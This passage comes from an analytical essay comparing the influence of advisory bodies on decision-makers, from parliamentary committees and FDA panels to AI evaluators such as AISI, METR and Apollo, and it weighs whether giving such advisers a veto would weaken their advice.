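The rival explanations in the last column are reasons why the same thing might have happened without the advice:

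| Case | Power held | Advice given | What changed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons select committees, 1997–2010 | Publication and reply | 1,831 recommendations to government | Government at least partly implemented 44% of those that researchers could check | Ministers already planned some of the changes |
| British Public Accounts Committee | Publication, reply and follow-up | Manage spending better | Departments reported finishing 94% of accepted actions | Modest requests, Treasury support and exaggerated reports |
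| Committees on eight draft bills | Publication and reply | 295 recommendations | Government accepted 43% | Ministers chose bills on which they were willing to listen |
| Australian intelligence committee | Publication and secret access | 109 changes to security bills | Government accepted all of them | The main parties had largely agreed beforehand |
| FDA drug committees, 2010–2021 | Public vote | For or against approval | FDA action matched 88% of votes | Both sides judged the same trials |
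| FDA committee on aducanumab | Public vote | The evidence is too weak | FDA approved the drug but required another trial | An internal FDA council also objected |
| AISI on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | Access and later publication | Repair these weaknesses | Both companies strengthened their filters | Other testers might have found the faults |
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Access and later publication | Findings on cyber skills | Anthropic released it only to partners | Anthropic had probably already decided |
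| US government testers on Fable 5 | Access, within a department that could issue orders | Unknown | Nothing known before the launch | The later withdrawal followed Amazon's finding and an order |
| US government on GPT-5.6 | Request, with an order possible | Start with approved partners | OpenAI staged the release and made changes | OpenAI feared an order and had doubts of its own |
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 | Access | Do not deploy this version | Anthropic retrained the model | Anthropic's staff had found the same fault |
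| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Access and publication after a check | Look again at claims about training | Anthropic corrected its risk report | Anthropic might have found the error later |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group on Astra | Private advice | Unknown | OpenAI slowed development | Embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Veto | Delay two models | The company did not resist | Engineers may have wanted more time |
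| OpenAI's well-being council | Private advice | Do not launch adult mode | OpenAI shelved it two months later | Lawsuits, investors and technical faults |
| Axon's board on face matching | Publication | Do not develop it | Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being | Axon had no product close to launch |
| Axon's board on the Taser drone | Consultation and resignation | Do not run a pilot | Axon paused the project | Wider public criticism |
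| West Midlands committee on serious violence | Publication and repeated review | Do not proceed | The national project shelved the model | A coding error had hidden poor accuracy |

In the AI cases with the clearest effects, advisers gave technical staff something they could check: AISI's attacks, METR's question about training, and the West Midlands committee's objections to a model that was usually wrong. In most of these cases, the advisers also shared the developers' aims. Anthropic wanted filters that worked and the police project's developers wanted accurate predictions, so their advisers had to supply facts and arguments but didn't have to change anyone's goals.

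An adviser is most useful when it shares the decision-maker's aims but knows different facts. Shared aims can also make an adviser look more influential than it is, as they probably did for Australia's intelligence committee.

Publicity best explains the paused drone and partly explains the end of adult mode. The shadow of hierarchy fits the GPT-5.6 case. There is much less evidence for anticipated reactions, and in the AI cases it consists mainly of one police employee's account.

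Several cases don't fit this condition well. The vote against aducanumab was public, nearly unanimous and based on trial data that FDA officials could examine, and they approved the drug anyway. This fits the condition only if officials put a very high value on giving desperate patients something to try, which might be true, but that kind of assumption would explain almost any decision. In Canberra, the Public Accounts Committee had an auditor's evidence, yet neither government agreed outright to even half of its recommendations, so checkable facts evidently don't persuade a government that objects to the remedy.

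Fable 5 is the clearest case in which access to the right official mattered more than the quality of the evidence. An investor's phone call about what was probably a minor jailbreak had more effect than thousands of hours of official and private testing.

Ministers eventually carried out about a fifth of the select committee recommendations they had softly rejected, often without any obvious new evidence. The reason may simply be that a policy had lost its champion or that refusing had stopped being useful. Committees can wait for such moments, and the Nuffield Foundation's summary of Russell and Benton's research lists persistence among the things that made them influential. Persistence is less useful to an AI tester, because the model may be obsolete in a year. A company can also abandon advice it once followed, as Axon did when it returned to face recognition.

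The comparison has serious limits. Half of the 18 cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, whose habits may not be typical. The four ways are also easy to apply in hindsight, because information, embarrassment or fear could explain almost any change of mind.

Secrecy and publicity distort the record further. Suppose a tester makes 100 suggestions, the developer quietly adopts 70 of them, and journalists hear about three refusals that ended in a quarrel. The public would know of three failures and no successes. For this reason, the record overrepresents resignations and leaks. A developer that publishes only flattering accounts of its testing biases the record in the other direction. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so a success rate calculated from the table would be meaningless.

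### How a veto could weaken advice

Giving the adviser a veto would arguably damage the advice, even though it seems the obvious remedy if persuasion fails when most of the harm falls on others.

An adviser can be blunter if it has no veto. METR could openly criticise the evidence for one of Anthropic's conclusions without taking a product off the market. If the same criticism had stopped a launch, METR would have faced angry customers and perhaps a lawsuit, and it might have waited until it was certain before speaking. A body with a veto is also partly responsible for everything it lets through. AISI refuses to call any model "safe", a policy that would be hard to maintain if every launch needed its consent.

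Companies might also reveal less to an oversight body that had a veto. OpenAI could share prototypes and internal documents with AISI knowing that the findings might improve the product but could not stop its sale. If AISI could block a launch, OpenAI's lawyers would have a reason to hand over only what the law required. The developer would then be the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, and the veto would move its interests further from the tester's.

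One argument for veto power is that it can discourage companies from withholding information. A drug company gives the FDA its trial results because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and the FDA can refuse approval if evidence is missing. An adviser can be just as suspicious of missing evidence, but an AI developer can launch anyway. This argument is convincing for tests that a regulator knows to request. It is weaker for an engineer's private worry or a half-built filter, which no official would think to ask about.

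There is also little evidence that vetoes make advisers timid. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto and still asked for two delays, though it may have let other doubtful models through. Advisers without a veto can also be timid, because they want a unanimous report or want to be invited back.

A government could avoid part of the problem by separating the job of advising from the power to block, as the United States does with drugs. FDA advisers can vote against a drug, but the agency decides whether to reject it. AISI could likewise keep working with developers' engineers while a different body held the power to stop a launch. Developers would still be somewhat guarded because they would expect AISI's findings to reach that body eventually. A rule against sharing the findings would leave that body to decide without the best evidence. Some loss of candour is probably worth accepting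 for models whose worst harms would fall mainly on people outside the company, because a frank but powerless adviser is least likely to stop those launches.
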